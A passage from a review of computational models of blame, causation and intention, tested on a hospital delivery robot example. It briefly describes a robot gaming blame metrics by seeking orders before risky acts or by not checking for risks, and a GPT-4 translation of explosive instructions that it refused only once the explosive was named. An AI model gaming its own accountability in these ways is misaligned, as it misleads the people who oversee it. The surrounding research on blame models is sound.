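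The weakest step is the inference that he intended the split. Most people would guess that he wanted to send more help and accepted the split as a downside. The program concludes that he wanted the split because the plan describes the help in the same way for one squad and for two, which leaves the split as the only relevant difference between the options. An engineer could fix this case by adding "stronger support" to the effects of sending two squads, but the mistake would recur wherever somebody forgot to list a benefit. For example, if the hospital robot's plan recorded that the medicine arrives by either route but not that the corridor is quicker, the program could infer that whoever chose the corridor wanted the crowding.

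The rules about coercion are also easy to exploit. Suppose the hospital robot points out that the corridor is crowded and proposes the detour, but takes the corridor when the nurse insists. The program would assign all the main responsibility to her, and it would do the same if the robot had obeyed without objecting. A robot that used this program to minimise its own blame would therefore benefit from getting a specific order before doing anything risky, even though the order would not make the corridor any safer for visitors.

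### How closely the program matched people

Mao and Gratch ran their main test with 48 graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants read short stories about a company, adapted from a well-known story by Joshua Knobe. Twelve people read all four stories and the other 36 read two each, which gave 30 sets of answers per story.

The environment is harmed in all four stories. In the first, the vice president proposes a new programme, citing a report that it will not harm the environment, and the chairman agrees. In the second, the vice president warns that the programme will do harm, but the chairman cares only about profit and orders it anyway. The third adds a counter-proposal for a harmless but less profitable programme, which the chairman ignores. In the fourth, the programme can be run in two equally profitable ways, only one of which is harmful.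 The chairman leaves the choice open, and the vice president picks the harmful one.

Participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the characters knew, wanted and intended and whether anyone had coerced them. They also marked the lines of the story they had relied on. Agreement between the program's answers and each participant's had an average kappa of 0.732, which by a common convention is substantial. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's rules also used much the same lines of evidence as the participants, with an average accuracy of 0.85.

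The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts as agreement every line that neither the rule nor the participant used. If a rule uses one line of a six-line story and a participant relies on a different one, the rule still scores 0.67, because neither used the other four. The researchers also used the program's rules as a guide when writing the stories, and translated each line into the program's notation themselves. The test shows that people's conclusions often match the rules in situations the rules were designed for.

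Finally, participants rated how much blame each character deserved, from 1 (little) to 6 (lots). The kappa figure does not cover these ratings. The table lists them beside the program's verdicts.

| Story | Average blame for the chairman | Average blame for the vice president | Program's choice | Program's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No warning of harm | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president | Low |
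| 2. Warning, then order | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman | Low |
| 3. Warning and counter-proposal, then order | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman | Low |
| 4. Free choice of method | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president | High |

In all four stories, the program picked the person whom people blamed more. But it did badly on the amount of blame. It gave a low degree of responsibility to the chairman who knew about the harm and ordered the programme anyway, though people's average blame rating for him, 5.63, was the highest in the study. The degree is low because the program treats the pollution as a side effect of making money, and therefore as unintended. Knowing about the harm in advance makes no difference at that step.

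This is a serious fault in a model for a delivery robot, which would hardly ever intend to hurt anyone. The program would assign the same low degree of responsibility for a collision nobody could have foreseen as for one the robot had expected and accepted for the sake of speed.

People also spread blame much more widely than the program did. They still gave the vice president who objected and was overruled a blame score of 3.23, only about half a point less than the one who gave a warning and then obeyed. If people judged the hospital robot the same way, getting the nurse to insist on the corridor would reduce the robot's blame but leave much of it.

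The participants' judgments of intention also differed from the program's. Ten of the 30 who read the second story thought the chairman intended to harm the environment. Guglielmo describes a group of theories in which an early moral reaction influences what people believe about causes and intentions. If those theories are right, some of the ten may have decided he meant the harm because they already thought badly of him. The program cannot reproduce this effect because it determines intention before blame.

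A second experiment, first reported in Mao and Gratch's *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models* (2005), compared the program with three other models. Twenty-seven students and staff read four stories about a ten-man firing squad and said who deserved blame for the prisoner's death. The first model always assigns blame to whoever physically caused the death, and the second to the highest authority. The third is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which depends on what an agent believed about the possible causal situations before acting.

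| Story | Physical cause | Highest authority | Chockler and Halpern | Mao and Gratch | Most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man unknowingly has live bullets; nobody gives an order | Man with live bullets | No answer | All the marksmen | All the marksmen | All the marksmen |
| A commander orders them to fire | Man with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all the marksmen | Commander | Commander |
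| They refuse, the commander insists and they fire | Man with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all the marksmen | Commander | Commander |
| The commander orders them to fire, but each chooses live bullets or blanks | Men with live bullets | Commander | Depends on how the modeller sets up the choice | Men with live bullets | Split between those men alone and those men with the commander |

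Mao and Gratch's program matched the most common answer in three stories and partly matched it in the fourth. In the first story, 19 of the 27 participants blamed every marksman, three blamed only the man with live bullets and five blamed nobody. The program also blames the men with blanks, because they tried to kill the prisoner and failed.

The comparison was less fair to Chockler and Halpern's method than it appears. In the second and third stories, their method gives the commander a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman only 1/10. The researchers scored this as a failure because it assigns everyone some blame, but it still blames the commander far more than the marksmen, as people did. The four stories also varied orders and freedom of choice, which Mao and Gratch's program was built to handle. The results still show that a model of blame must account for orders, and that always blaming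 the person in charge is too crude.

### Replacing yes or no with more or less

Emmett Tomai and Kenneth Forbus used the company ratings to build a different model. They objected that an earlier version of Mao's program, which had produced the results in the company table, treats intention, coercion and foreknowledge as present or absent, although Shaver describes them as matters of degree. They also objected that the program gives all the blame to one person, or to one group acting together, and that its labels "high" and "low" do not fit the ratings.

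Their alternative uses qualitative process theory, which Forbus developed for reasoning about quantities without putting numbers on them. Intention, coercion, foreknowledge and responsibility can each be zero or some positive amount. The model only works out which of two amounts is larger, where it can. This suits the psychology because Shaver says that more intention brings more responsibility but gives no units for either.

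The model first identifies everyone who could be responsible: the person who performed the harmful action, anyone who coerced that person, and anyone with authority over the action. If someone with authority knows that a subordinate might cause harm and does nothing to prevent it, they have abdicated that authority, and the model also assesses their intention. The model then places each person in one of four modes of judgement. Responsibility always rises from one mode to the next, and a single variable determines the order within each mode.

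| Mode, from least to most responsible | What sets the order within the mode | Company characters in it |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm without foreseeing it | How far they should have foreseen it | Both characters in story 1 |
| Foresaw the harm but did not intend it | How much they foresaw | None |
| Intended the harm under coercion | Strength of the coercion: the stronger it is, the less responsible they are | Vice presidents in stories 2 and 3 |
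| Intended the harm without coercion | Strength of the intention | Chairmen in stories 2, 3 and 4; vice president in story 4 |

"Intended" has a broad meaning here. If people are certain that an action will cause harm and perform or authorise it anyway, the model infers that they intended the harm at least a little. The profit-seeking chairman therefore falls in the top mode, which is consistent with the ratings.

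In the third mode, the published formula makes responsibility rise with coercion, but according to the worked example, stronger coercion lowers it, as Shaver's theory requires. Anyone who implements this mode should check the formula's sign.

The four stories contain eight characters, which makes 28 pairs. The model put 23 pairs in the same order as the average ratings, left four undecided and got one wrong. The undecided pairs all fell within a single mode. For example, the first story doesn't show whether the chairman or the vice president had more reason to foresee the pollution. At least one of the 23 successes could easily be luck, because it depends on a difference of 0.04 between the vice presidents in the first two stories.

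The model got one pair wrong, the vice presidents in stories 1 and 3. The vice president in story 1 did not know that the programme would cause harm. The one in story 3 knew and argued against it, but carried it out under orders. In Shaver's ordering, a person who knowingly does harm under coercion is more responsible than one who did not know, so the vice president in story 3 should get more blame. People gave more blame to the vice president in story 1 (3.73) than to the one in story 3 (3.23).

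That counts against Shaver because, in his strict ordering, someone who knew about the harm can never be less blameworthy than someone who did not, no matter how strongly the first person was coerced. Tomai and Forbus suspect that participants were responding to how much each vice president wanted the programme, a factor outside the theory. The vice president in story 1 had proposed it, and the one in story 3 had tried to stop it.

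Participants may instead have thought that a vice president who proposes a programme ought to check its effects more carefully. The path model can accommodate either explanation because it allows for good reasons on one path and a neglected obligation on the other, without ranking every case on one path above every case on the other. A half-point gap on one pair of stories is not enough to refute Shaver's theory, but an engineer should not build Shaver's ordering into a robot as a fixed rule.

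In *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, Tomai and Forbus (2008) removed the part of the ordering that had failed. For people who did not foresee the harm, responsibility now depends on how much control they had over the cause, an idea taken from Weiner. In the model, people closer to the source of the false information had more control. This correctly puts the first vice president, who cited the mistaken report, above the chairman who relied on it. The model no longer compares people who did not foresee the harm with people who acted under coercion. It orders 21 of the 28 pairs, all correctly.

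The new version avoids the error partly by making fewer comparisons. It drops four that the old version made, three of them correct, and adds one. The researchers also tested it on the same ratings that had exposed the problem, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on new stories. They did improve the test by having a language program translate the stories into the model's notation, with a person choosing between readings of ambiguous sentences. This left the researchers less room to adjust the input to suit the model.

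No character in the stories acts in the mode most relevant to the hospital robot. A robot that takes the corridor knows that it might hit somebody, but it does not intend to and is not certain to. The stories don't test how people judge that kind of risk, so the high scores are no evidence that either version of the model would rank the robot's options correctly.

### What the programs leave out

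Mao and Gratch say they have not yet modelled excuses and justifications, and Tomai and Forbus also leave them out. The hospital robot's best defence for using the corridor is that the patient could not wait, but neither program can count this as a justification. Mao and Gratch's program can give credit for the prompt delivery as a good outcome, but it calculates credit and blame separately for each outcome, so the patient's need would not reduce the blame for the visitor's fall. A designer could follow the path model and add a step that lowers blame when the robot has a good reason, but would need new ratings to find out how much each reason lowers it.

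Negligence is almost as big a gap. Mao and Gratch's program assigns the same low degree of responsibility to a person who failed to take an obvious precaution as to one who took every precaution. They mention that Melissen's 2008 master's thesis added a model of negligence. Tomai and Forbus's first version includes what an agent should have known, but someone has to supply that information, and nobody supplied it in their test. For a robot, that information would have to include facts such as its camera's range and how often visitors step out of doorways.

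The programs also evaluate each event separately, without considering character. They would return the same answer for a robot's first collision and its tenth, but the nurses would judge the tenth differently because by then they would think of the robot as careless. The programs also don't infer traits such as forgetfulness from an incident, which Briggs wanted a delivery robot to learn about the people it works with.

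### What the robot has to know first

To run either program, the robot needs a plan that lists every relevant action and its effects, including harmful ones. It also needs to know who has authority over each action, how good or bad each outcome is, and what people have said to each other. Mao and Gratch could take much of this from their training system, whose designers had written the plans and stored every conversation as a list of speech acts. In a hospital, somebody would have to write the plan, and the robot would have to work out whether "can you get this upstairs?" is a request or an order.

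The programs also need an outcome that has already happened. To compare the corridor with the detour beforehand, the robot would have to simulate taking each route and run a program on each bad result it could lead to.

The robot should predict blame from the observer's point of view. Mao and Gratch designed their program to judge events from what a particular person knows and has seen, and people with different information may reach different verdicts. The robot's logs record that it slowed down before the collision, but a nurse who only heard the crash doesn't know that. If the robot fed those logs into the program, it would predict how much someone who had read them would blame it.

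The robot could also be wrong about what the nurse knows. Mao and Gratch's rules assume that a person who has been told something knows it. But nine of the 30 participants who read the third company story said the chairman did not know about the harmless alternative, even though the vice president had just described it to him. Most of the nine pointed to the chairman's reply, in which he orders the new programme without mentioning the alternative. The researchers think these participants were looking for a sign that he had taken in the information. A robot that warns a nurse about a crowded corridor should therefore wait for her to acknowledge the warning before it counts her as informed.

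Even with all this information, the robot could not use either program to weigh a small chance of a serious injury against a near-certain delay. In Mao and Gratch's plans, an action has an effect always, never, or only under a stated condition, such as live bullets in the rifle. The plan can record that the robot will hit a visitor if one steps out, but not how likely that is. Tomai and Forbus's model might rank the injury as more blameworthy than the delay, but it would not show how much more, so the robot could not work out how small the chance of injury would have to be for the corridor to be the better choice.

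## Calculating a degree of blameworthiness from a causal model

Unlike the programs built on attribution theory, the definitions by Joseph Halpern and his co-authors use probabilities. They give each option a number for how much blame it deserves, so the hospital robot can weigh a small chance of injuring a visitor against a larger chance of delivering the medicine late.

### Causal models and interventions

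A causal model consists of variables and equations that show what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. A very simple model of the corridor needs only two variables. R is 1 if the robot takes the corridor and 0 if it takes the detour. F is 1 if a visitor falls over the robot and 0 if nobody does. There is also a background condition, U, which the model does not try to explain. U is 1 if a visitor steps backwards out of a doorway at the wrong moment. The equation for F is:

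F = R × U

A visitor falls only if the robot is in the corridor and somebody steps out in front of it. Suppose both happen, so F is 1. To test whether the detour would have prevented the fall, the modeller sets R to 0 by hand, which is called an intervention, and recalculates F with U and the equation unchanged. F is now 0, so the visitor would not have fallen.

An intervention can give a different result from the robot's logs. If staff send the robot on the detour only on the busiest days, the detour might look as dangerous as the corridor in the logs, because every route is riskier on a busy day. The intervention changes only the route and keeps the day the same.

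An act can cause an outcome even if a backup would have produced the same outcome without it. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own rock if she doesn't. Checking only whether the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw would miss that her throw was the cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause solves this by letting the modeller hold some facts fixed, in this case that Billy did not throw. With that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused it to shatter.

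### Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame

An act either is or is not a cause of an outcome, but people often consider one cause more responsible than another. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) assigns an act that caused an outcome a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

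If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six votes would already have been decisive, so k would be 0 and the degree would be 1. The five who voted for the loser would have a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could use the same number to look for weak points, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause a failure on its own.

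This calculation assumes that everybody knows the facts. An agent who is about to act usually doesn't, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thinks possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. In the firing-squad story without a commander, the man with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0. But none of the ten knew who had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the man with live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

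Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely when she throws her rock: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will hit it at the same moment as hers, her rock will hit it before his, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. The degree of 1 when her rock hits first depends on allowing the modeller to imagine that Billy throws and misses. If Billy never misses, that degree drops to 1/2, which lowers her degree of blame to 1/2 as well. A designer who uses these definitions therefore has to decide which imaginary situations are reasonable.

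Neither degree accounts for what else the agent could have done. Chockler and Halpern say President Truman was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong, one would also have to consider the alternatives and their likely results.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build the alternatives into the calculation. Call the agent's action a, an alternative a′ and the bad outcome φ. The calculation starts with how much likelier the action made the outcome:

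δ = max(0, probability of φ after a − probability of φ after a′)

To find the probability of φ after a, the modeller intervenes to set the action to a in every situation that might be the real one, then adds up the probabilities of the situations where φ follows. The same procedure gives the probability after a′. If a′ would have made φ more likely than a would, δ is 0, so blame is never negative.

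The next term is a discount for what the alternative would have cost:

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) is the expected cost of performing the action, which can include time, effort, danger and distress. If the alternative has a higher expected cost than the action, the difference reduces the blame. Otherwise the discount is 1 and the blame is unchanged. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N gives cost less weight.

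Blameworthiness can depend heavily on N, as in the case of the man who could save a stranger only by giving up his own life. The stranger's death depends entirely on his choice, so δ is 1. Suppose dying has a cost of 100 and doing nothing has a cost of 0. If N is 101, the discount factor is 1/101 and his blameworthiness is about 0.01. If N is 1,000, his blameworthiness is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation, which also leaves room for abuse.

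Finally, the modeller multiplies δ by the discount for each alternative and takes the largest result:

degree of blameworthiness of a for φ = the maximum, over all a′, of δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Because of the maximum, an agent can't escape blame by pointing to an alternative that was just as bad when a better one was available. But a better alternative counts only if it would have made this particular outcome less likely, so the agent in the lever example bears no blame for the five people who would have died anyway.

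Other researchers have kept this structure but changed what counts as a cost. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the definition to decisions that people and AI systems make together, and discounts blame by the improvement in efficiency.

The formula doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, or even whether it is bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have shot Tom but did nothing, so Tom lived. The formula gives Bob a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for Tom being alive. They therefore define praiseworthiness separately. It compares an action with a default, such as doing nothing, and is 0 if the agent didn't intend the good outcome. Without a measure of badness, a robot couldn't distinguish a 0.1 for a bruise from a 0.1 for a death.

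### Whose probabilities to use

The modeller can put any set of probabilities into the definition, including the ones the agent should have had. If the definition allowed only the probabilities the agent did have, the drunk driver and the lazy doctor would both get low scores, and a robot could lower its own score by not checking for risks.

Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories use different beliefs: what the agent actually believed beforehand, what it should have believed beforehand, or what it believes afterwards. After a patient dies, the doctor will probably think it more likely that the drug was dangerous, so using her later beliefs will raise her degree of blame. A robot choosing a route has no later beliefs to use. It should use what it ought to know, which would include the hospital's incident reports as well as its own logs.

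Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will disagree about what a reasonable agent ought to have known. They suggest that future work could try a set of probability measures instead of a single one. A designer can do something similar by repeating the calculation with a range of probabilities and checking whether the robot's choice changes.

### The hospital robot's three options

Suppose the designer has settled on these figures:

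| Option | Chance of knocking someone over | Chance of late medicine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Detour | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0.40 | 2 |

The costs cover battery charge and the robot's time. They leave out the harm from late medicine, which would otherwise count twice. N is 10.

To find the corridor's blameworthiness for a collision, the designer compares the corridor with both alternatives. The detour would have reduced the risk by 0.09 at an extra cost of 2, and multiplying by the discount of 0.8 gives 0.072. Waiting would have reduced the risk by 0.10 at an extra cost of 1, and multiplying by the discount of 0.9 gives 0.09. The corridor's blameworthiness for a collision is the larger result, 0.09. Its blameworthiness for late medicine is 0, because neither alternative would have made lateness less likely.

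The detour carries a collision risk of 0.01 that waiting would have avoided. Waiting also has a lower cost, so there is no discount and the detour's blameworthiness for a collision is 0.01. Compared with the corridor, the detour raises the probability that the medicine is late by 0.08. The corridor also has a lower cost, so the detour's blameworthiness for lateness is 0.08. Waiting cannot cause a collision, but it raises the probability of lateness by 0.38 compared with the corridor. There is again no discount, so its blameworthiness for lateness is 0.38.

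Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. The robot needs a single number per option, so the last two columns below add the two degrees, first unweighted and then with the collision weighted three times as heavily. Neither the adding nor the weighting is part of their definition.

| Option | Blameworthiness for a collision | Blameworthiness for late medicine | Plain sum | Sum with collisions weighted by 3 |
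|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Detour | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The corridor and the detour tie under the plain sum, because it counts a fall and a late dose as equally bad. With the extra weight on collisions, the detour is clearly best. The designer doesn't have to defend the exact weight of 3, because the detour is best for any weight above 1 and below 30. Above 30, the robot should wait.

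With the weight at 3, the detour also stays ahead for every permitted value of N. The collision risk matters more, but the detour remains the best choice as long as the risk of a collision in the corridor is above about 0.04. Suppose the robot estimated that risk from its own logs and got 0.02 because its bumper doesn't register light contact. The corridor's weighted score would fall to about 0.05, and the robot would drive into the crowd. Using the probabilities the robot should have had avoids this error, which is the practical reason for using them.

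Because the degrees are added together, an option that the robot would never choose can affect its choice between the other two. The corridor gets its 0.09 from the comparison with waiting, although waiting is the worst option overall. Without waiting, the corridor's plain sum would drop to 0.072 and the detour's to 0.08, so the corridor would have a slightly lower sum instead of tying with the detour. The designer should check for this effect before adding or removing options.

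### A separate test for intention

In the trolley case, pulling the lever raises the chance of death for the one man on the side track from 0 to 1. If neither choice has a cost, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for his death is 1, the highest possible. An agent who pulls the lever to save the five gets the same score as one who has always wanted the man dead and is glad of the excuse, because the formula doesn't include the reason for the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that many people would say the first agent is responsible for the death but should not be blamed for it.

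Under their counterfactual test of intention, an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. To apply the test, the modeller fixes the outcome at the value it would have after the action, then checks whether some alternative action becomes at least as good for the agent.

Suppose the agent wants as few deaths as possible and scores each one as −1. Pulling the lever scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would score −6, so the agent would still pull it. The agent therefore did not intend his death. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would score 0 and the agent would have no reason to pull it, which shows that it intended to save them.

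Some agents have more than one reason for acting. Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason for acting if all of them were guaranteed. For Louis, that set contains both deaths.

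Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which variables the modeller chooses. In a variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back to the main line, and the train stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the agent counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent counts as intending to kill him. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this variant, but whether the formal test reflects that depends on the choice of variables.

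The modeller's choice of alternatives also matters. Suppose an agent could save two people by ruining a new pair of shoes, but saves only one and keeps the shoes clean. If the only alternative in the model is doing nothing, the agent intended only to save that person. Adding the option of saving both reveals that the agent also intended to protect the shoes. A designer who wants to know whether a robot is putting its own convenience first should therefore compare its choice with the morally best option, not just with doing nothing.

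Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define what it means to intend a result, but their definition has a fault. It requires the agent to have intended to affect the outcome, and the result to be the best one the agent thought possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a recommender system that shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system although the system cannot cause it. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends people to "watch" while asleep but does not intend the watching that it causes. Ward and colleagues correct this by asking which outcomes, in which circumstances, gave the agent its reason for acting. Under their version, an agent can only intend outcomes it believes it can influence.

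Suppose the hospital robot takes the corridor to save time. It would have even more reason to do so if a visitor were going to fall whichever route it took, so it does not intend the fall. A robot built to knock people over would intend it, but both robots would have a blameworthiness of 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blameworthiness and intention separate because they don't know how to combine them. A designer could report both, which would at least let a human reviewer see the difference between the two robots.

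### Making an outcome likelier and causing it

An action can raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes an example in which two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first bullet kills him, and he collapses before the second can hit him. The second assassin may have made the death more likely but did not cause it. Beckers concludes that the second assassin is not responsible for the death, although shooting was still blameworthy.

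Conversely, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can assign no blame for a murder. Suppose each assassin is certain that the other will shoot, and both bullets hit the victim's heart at the same moment. Neither assassin thinks that shooting makes the death more likely, because both think it is already certain. Both therefore have a degree of blameworthiness of 0, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

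Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in another case. Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if the poisoning doesn't happen. If Black is certain to succeed, Jones has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, although he intends to kill Smith. They think this is reasonable, partly because nobody could be certain that such a backup would work, and any doubt about whether Black would succeed gives Jones some blameworthiness. Beckers disagrees, and thinks people can deserve blame for an outcome they could not have made less likely if they chose to be the ones who caused it.

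A degree of blameworthiness cannot depend only on the agent's chance of causing the outcome. Beckers imagines a bomb that explodes if either of two switches is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. If the second assassin turns on his own, he causes the explosion only if the first switch stays off, which has a probability of 40%. If he leaves his switch off, the bomb explodes with a probability of 60%, and because of the way the detonators are wired, leaving the switch off would then count as a cause. Turning his switch on therefore minimises his chance of causing the explosion, even though it makes the explosion certain.

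Beckers therefore puts the probability of the outcome first. An agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome and the agent believed that one of two things was true of some alternative. Either the alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or it would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. To calculate a degree, the modeller compares the action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely, breaking any tie by choosing the one least likely to cause it:

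degree of responsibility = rise in the probability of the outcome + α × rise in the probability of causing it

If the second rise is negative, it counts as 0. The weight α sets how much causing the outcome matters, and Beckers does not recommend a value. For the two assassins who were certain of each other, the first term is 0 and the second is α, so both are now responsible.

If the hospital robot knocks over a visitor in the corridor, its degree of responsibility is 0.10 + 0.10α. If nobody falls, it is 0, because there is nothing to be responsible for. To use the measure in advance, the robot would have to calculate how responsible it would be if somebody fell. For a collision, the 0.10α term only scales up the first term, since nothing else in the example could knock the visitor over. The extra term would matter more when several agents could cause the same harm.

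Beckers's measure can't replace Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's in the robot, because it leaves out the cost of the alternatives. Beckers treats responsibility as a precondition for blame, and leaves costs and the badness of the outcome to later work. The measure would be more useful after an accident, when investigators want to know whether the robot's action actually caused the harm.

### How much computation this takes

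Calculating blameworthiness takes little computation once the model exists. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of possible situations and actions. The hospital case takes a few subtractions and multiplications. However, each yes-or-no background condition, such as whether a door is open, can double the number of possible situations, so a model with 20 such conditions has about a million.

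Causation and intention are harder to compute. To decide whether an act caused an outcome, a program has to find a set of facts to hold fixed and then confirm that no smaller cause would suffice. In general, this belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that their test of intention is equally hard. Calculating Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility requires solving a series of such problems, though their number grows slowly with the size of the model.

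These results describe the worst case, and a delivery robot's calculations should be much easier. The test of intention is manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent. The program has three sets to check for two outcomes and 1,023 for ten. Finding the probabilities and costs is the harder job for the hospital. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that agents do not simply "have" these numbers and that constructing them takes real effort.

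### Measuring intention in learned policies

The test of intention also assumes that somebody knows what the agent wants and believes. This holds for the hospital robot if an engineer wrote down its costs and probabilities, but not for a robot that learned its policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error.

It isn't clear that such a robot can have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions bring rewards but don't build a model of the world. It applies a legal definition from Duff, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that an agent could be said to want whatever it is rewarded for. Whether it has the required belief is more doubtful because, without a model, it doesn't know what its action will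 lead to.

Ward and colleagues avoid the question by looking only at behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. For example, one agent in the video game CoinRun had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. The same test would suit a delivery robot in simulation. If the robot learns that a porter has already delivered the medicine and still drives through the crowd, it has some other reason for doing so.

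The test can mislead if guaranteeing the outcome changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) has since used the test to build benchmarks that measure whether language models have consistent intentions.

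Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention with two numbers, which first appeared in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). The first is *agency*, the difference between the highest and lowest probability of an outcome under any reasonable policy. It shows how much the agent could affect the outcome. The second is the *intention quotient*, which shows where the agent's own policy falls within that range:

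intention quotient = (probability under the agent's policy − lowest probability) / agency

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring about the outcome and 0 if the agent does as much as possible to avoid it.

Cano Córdoba tests the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian. A parked truck blocked the car's view and a puddle made the road slippery. The method reports evidence for or against intention only if the average agency is at least 0.5. It reports evidence of intention if the average quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence against it if the quotient is 0.25 or lower. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was only 0.18, so there was too little evidence either way. The program then generated similar accidents with a less slippery road, a clearer view or a different pedestrian. With 20 of these added, the quotient rose to 0.84 and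 the agency to 0.50, so the method reported evidence of intention. This was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. The analysis took about five minutes, which is acceptable after an accident but far too slow for choosing a route.

A cautious driver in the same scenario had a quotient of 0.14. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian had a quotient of 0.53, which stayed between the thresholds even after 100 versions of the accident. The ranking of the three drivers is sensible, but Cano Córdoba designed the drivers and the scenario, and nobody has yet checked whether people would judge the drivers the same way.

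For a single decision, the intention quotient multiplied by the agency is the agent's probability of bringing about the outcome minus the lowest possible probability. This equals Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness without the discount for cost. Like theirs, the measure therefore cannot distinguish a trolley agent who only wants to save the five from one who wants the man on the side track dead. Pulling the lever gives the man the highest possible chance of dying, so the quotient and the agency are both 1 for either agent. An investigator could separate the two by adding a version with nobody on the main track, where only the agent who wants the man dead would pull the lever, but somebody has to think of including that version.

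The same thing happens in the hospital. The corridor has the highest chance of a collision of the three options, so a robot that takes it has a quotient of 1 for hitting visitors. The method would report too little evidence because the agency is only 0.10, but the agency is low because the robot has little influence over whether anyone falls. On a much more crowded day, a robot that was merely in a hurry could pass both thresholds.

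Cano Córdoba accepts that the method can mistake a fault for an intention. If a car misreads 30 km/h signs as 80, it will appear to be speeding on purpose. Cano Córdoba replies that, for other road users, a car that always speeds in slow areas is no different from one that does so on purpose. This is a fair reason to hold the manufacturer to a high standard, but engineers still need to know whether to repair the camera or change the car's goals.

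*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm instead of its behaviour. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. By this standard, collisions in the corridor are unintentional if the engineers designed the robot to deliver medicine quickly, even if it often hits people. The engineers could still be blameworthy for those collisions if a slightly slower design would have prevented most of them.

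## Using language models to judge blame

To calculate how blameworthy choosing the corridor was, a designer had to write down three options, six probabilities and three costs. The programs built on attribution theory also need information about what each person intended and who had authority over whom. But the hospital robot starts with camera images, a map and a nurse's spoken request to be quick.

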